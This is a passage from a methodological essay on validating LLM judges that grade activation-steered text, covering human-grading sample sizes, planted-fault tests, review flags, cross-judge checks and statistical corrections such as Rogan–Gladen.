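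The correction, which is the difference between the two biases, has a margin of error of about ±0.14 with 138 human-graded texts per method and the same standard deviation of 0.6. That margin is too small to undo this reversal. A corrected gap of only 0.10 would take about 277 texts per method to establish. The subgroup limit is 0.08 points in this example, and showing that a judge's true bias is within it would take about 216 human-graded texts per method, even if the measured bias were zero.

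The work grows with the number of methods, so an experimenter should start with the comparison that the conclusion depends on. If prompting scores a full point higher than a steering method on a scale of 0 to 2, a few dozen texts per method are enough to rule out a reversal of their ranking.

### Planted faults

An experimenter can find some of a judge's weaknesses without human grading by damaging acceptable responses in a known way and checking whether the grade that should fall does. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022), an ETS guide, recommends a similar test to developers of essay-scoring systems. It tells them to feed known atypical responses into the system and evaluate its performance on those separately, so that good results on ordinary responses don't hide a failure.

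For steered text, the faults should resemble those that steering causes:

| Alteration | Grade that should fall | Grades that should stay about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Paste in a second copy of the response | Fluency | Concept, instruction |
| Shuffle the sentences | Coherence | Concept, instruction |
| Pair the response with a different prompt | Instruction | Concept, fluency |
| Insert the concept's name at random points | Fluency | Instruction |
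| Replace the second half with one repeated sentence | Fluency | None need stay the same |

Inserting concept words at random may raise the concept grade from 0 to 1, since AxBench's rubric gives a 1 for awkward use of the concept. A 2 would mean that the judge is rewarding the presence of the words, however badly they fit. Shuffling the sentences tests whether the judge notices incoherence and whether the rubric accounts for it. If no grade covers coherence, as in AxBench, the experimenter has to add one that does.

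The tests should include duplicated text because it has fooled essay graders from e-rater to a recent neural network, although one LLM-based system marked it down. Xenos and colleagues screened their human raters for this before grading began, excluding anyone who didn't give a fluency grade of 0 to a response that repeated one sentence three times. Requiring the judge to pass the same test would take almost no effort.

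If 100 responses are each altered in five ways and every altered version gets three grades, the test takes 1,500 calls to the judge. If the judge lowers the fluency grade of all 100 responses with a given fault, its true failure rate on that fault is probably below 3%. This result applies only to that fault. A judge that penalises a pasted copy of a response can still miss the repetition when a steered model restates one idea in slightly different words.

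*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from RAND, an American research organisation, that automates part of this testing. The software rewrites responses so that they clearly break the rubric, which should change the judge's verdict. It also paraphrases them, changes their length or alters only the spacing, and the verdict should then stay the same. It submits identical responses more than once to check whether the judge is consistent.

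Dev and colleagues tried four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only 40% of the paraphrases. That test used ten samples, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and matching a score exactly is harder on a six-point scale than on a yes-or-no question. All four judges' essay scores correlated with the expected scores at 0.90 or more. These mismatches still matter for steering, because an experimenter comparing neighbouring steering strengths needs small differences in score to be meaningful.

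Human review matters when a language model writes the faults. In the harness's test on transcripts of AI agents, a person had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts that were supposed to contain violations. Mechanical alterations, such as pasting a response twice, need no such review, so they are the best place to start.

### Flags that send text to people

Some text will be too strange for a judge to score reliably, even if the judge does well on planted faults. Exam programs mark such responses with advisory flags. In one case study in the ETS guide, a writing test flagged responses that were blank, too short, off-topic, or in the wrong language. The program's developers retested these flags every year and after each upgrade.

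An experimenter could flag steered responses that have very few distinct words for their length, extremely high or low perplexity, or an unexpected change of language. A person then grades the flagged responses, and those grades replace the judge's. The flagged responses have to stay in the results, because discarding them would cause the same problem as a coherence filter.

Flags can miss broken text, or catch harmless text from one method more often than from another. A person should therefore also grade a random sample of unflagged responses. If a sample of 100 contains no broken text, the flags are probably missing it in fewer than 3% of unflagged responses. Flags should also be tested on text unlike the kind they were designed to catch. E-rater's detector for BABEL essays had a perfect record, but that record came from essays by the same generator it was built to detect.

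Under weak steering, having people grade every flagged response takes little time. But if half of 400 responses at a high strength are flagged, grading those 200 would take nearly six hours at the pace of the raters in the study by Xenos and colleagues. The experimenter could instead have people grade a random quarter of the flagged responses and count each grade four times. A 50% flag rate is also a finding in its own right, and usually a good reason to lower the strength.

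### A different judge for the final score

The ETS guide calls for separate samples to build and evaluate an essay-scoring program, so that the program isn't credited for predicting scores it learned from. Researchers make the same mistake in steering when they use a judge to choose a steering strength and then report that judge's score for it. Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the judge's consistent errors, so the final score should come from people or from a judge that wasn't used to choose the strength.

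The clearest sign of failure is a drop in a second judge's scores specifically at the chosen strength. Suppose judge A's average score is 0.9 at strength 2 and 1.2 at strength 3, so the experimenter picks strength 3. Judge B's averages are 0.8 at strength 2 and 0.5 at strength 3. Judge B may be harsher in general, but that can't explain why it scores strength 3 lower than strength 2. A person should read the responses at both strengths before anyone reports a winner.

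*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes a large cross-judge check that comes close to this. It covers 88,000 responses that more than one judge scored, from 39 steering settings and a prompting baseline for each of 20 concepts. Each judge picks its own best setting for each concept, and the researchers correlate the best scores across judges. This is a good test of whether the judges agree about which concepts are easy to steer. But each judge scores the setting it picked, so errors that made a setting look good can inflate both sets of scores. Using judge B's existing score for the setting judge A picked would address this without generating or grading any new text.

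### A criterion outside the judge

Williamson and colleagues also want automated scores to relate to independent measures the way human scores do. For essays, those measures include course grades and scores on other parts of the test. For steered text, the best measure is usually accuracy on questions with known answers. If a judge's grades stay level while accuracy falls sharply, the grades are a poor guide to the quality of the answers.

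The accuracy has to be measured on the same responses that the judge grades, so separate tests of knowledge and mathematics, like those Yang and colleagues used, aren't enough. Macocco and colleagues also object to MMLU, a common choice for such tests, because its multiple-choice format can't detect changes in how a model writes and because factual recall has little to do with typical steering goals, such as a new persona.

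The check takes almost no effort where an answer key exists, but it is harder for qualities such as warmth or humour, which have no correct answer. Wood and colleagues cite an idea from Powers, Escoffery and Duchnowski (2015) that could help. One group of people reads each essay carefully, and another reads it quickly. The program's scores are more likely to be valid if they match the careful readers' scores better. The same comparison would be informative for fluent falsehoods, because a hurried reader is likely to miss an invented fact. A judge that agrees best with hurried readers is probably scoring surface features of the text.

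### Why agreement between judges isn't enough

Agreement between two LLM judges doesn't prove that both are right. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Jafari, Xue and Salim treated it as proof. They wanted to predict whether steering had worked from signals inside the model, such as how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next words. To train the predictor, they needed a success score for each steered text. Human grading is slow, and they considered it infeasible at large scale, so they used judges' scores as the ground truth.

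Researchers first compared GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges under 72 conditions, covering every combination of nine concepts, two ways of finding a steering vector, two ways of applying it and two Gemma models. Every text continued the words "I think" and was 30 tokens long. The judges' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.78 and an ordinary correlation of 0.84. The researchers took this agreement as support for using LLM judges in the rest of the study.

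The judges disagreed considerably about how well steering had worked, with Gemini giving an average score of 0.40 and GPT-4o-mini 0.22. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that penalises such gaps, was only 0.23, but it rose to 0.85 after the researchers rescaled each judge's scores to have the same average and spread. Once those match, alpha is nearly the same as the correlation, so the 0.85 adds little independent evidence of agreement. The paper describes its intraclass correlation of 0.78 as a measure of absolute agreement, but putting the published test statistic into the formula for consistency, which ignores a constant gap between judges, also gives 0.78.

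Rescaling is reasonable if the aim is only to rank conditions. But it can't show which judge, if either, scores at the right level, and an experimenter needs that level to know whether steering usually succeeds.

Two judges can agree because they share an error. Suppose that 20% of the variation in each judge's scores comes from the true quality of the text, 60% from a shared bias toward concept words, and 20% from the judge's own noise. If these parts are independent, the two judges' scores correlate at 0.80, but each judge's scores correlate with true quality at only $\sqrt{0.20}$, or 0.45. If the judges shared no error, the same 0.80 would imply a correlation with quality of $\sqrt{0.80}$, or 0.89. Agreement between the judges can't distinguish these cases, and adding a third judge with the same bias wouldn't help.

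The predictor explained 47% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 54% of the variation in Gemini's, a respectable result, but some of what it learned could be habits the judges share. To check the judges' scores, one person could have rated two texts from each of the 72 conditions, 144 in all. That would take about four hours at the pace in the study by Xenos and colleagues, and probably less for texts this short.

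Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement because it means at least one judge is wrong. Comparing judges is therefore a good way to find texts that people should read, but it can't replace human reading.

### Correcting scores from a small human sample

A judge that fails some of these tests may still be useful if the experimenter can measure and remove its errors. The simplest method, a form of prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average grade over a large set of texts and subtracts its average bias on a smaller set that people have also graded. If the judge gives 2,000 responses an average fluency grade of 1.40, and its grades average 0.25 points higher than human grades on the 138 responses that people also graded, the corrected average is 1.15. With a standard deviation of 0.6 for the differences and 0.7 for the judge's grades, the margin of error is about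 ±0.10. Using only the 138 human grades, with a standard deviation of 0.8, would give ±0.13.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen method corrects the judge's pass rate by subtracting the rate of wrong passes and dividing by Youden's J. The corrected rate can be unstable when people have graded few texts, because small errors in the estimated rates have a large effect when J is small.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to reduce this instability. The method first uses the human-graded texts to calculate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. It then looks for the true failure rate, and the error rates within those ranges, that together best explain both the human-graded sample and the larger set with only the judge's verdicts.

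Suppose people have marked 20 texts as bad and the judge wrongly passed two of them. The method's default range for the rate of wrong passes then runs from about 6% to 22%. More graded texts would narrow the range. Restricting the rate to this range makes the estimates vary less from sample to sample, but it can introduce some bias if the true rate lies outside the range. The method's average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that lets error rates vary with the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human grades were scarce.

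All of this assumes that both sets of texts come from the same model, as Shen and colleagues state in a footnote. Each steering strength counts as a different model because the judge's error rates can change with strength.

The invented judge that passed 95% of ordinary text and 40% of degenerate text shows what can happen when an experimenter ignores this. It reported a pass rate of 67.5% when half of the responses were degenerate. Suppose that people had graded only unsteered text, in which the bad responses were merely clumsy and the judge passed 10% of them. The Rogan–Gladen correction with those error rates gives

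$$\frac{0.675 - 0.10}{0.95 - 0.10} = 67.6\%,$$

when the true rate is 50%. The correction has achieved nothing, but the experimenter now has a figure that looks more trustworthy than the original. The method of Shen and colleagues wouldn't fix this if the plausible ranges came from the same unsteered sample. A range of 6% to 22% excludes the true rate of 40%, so the restriction would keep the estimate away from the right answer. Combining human grades from unsteered text with judge verdicts on steered text also violates the method's assumption about where the texts come from.

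Adjusting for the judge's confidence may help when that confidence is low on strange text, but not when the judge gives repetitive text a passing score with high confidence. The reliable fix is to have people grade a new sample at each steering strength, which the agreement test already requires. Researchers can use the same 138 texts to measure the judge's bias at that strength and correct its average score.
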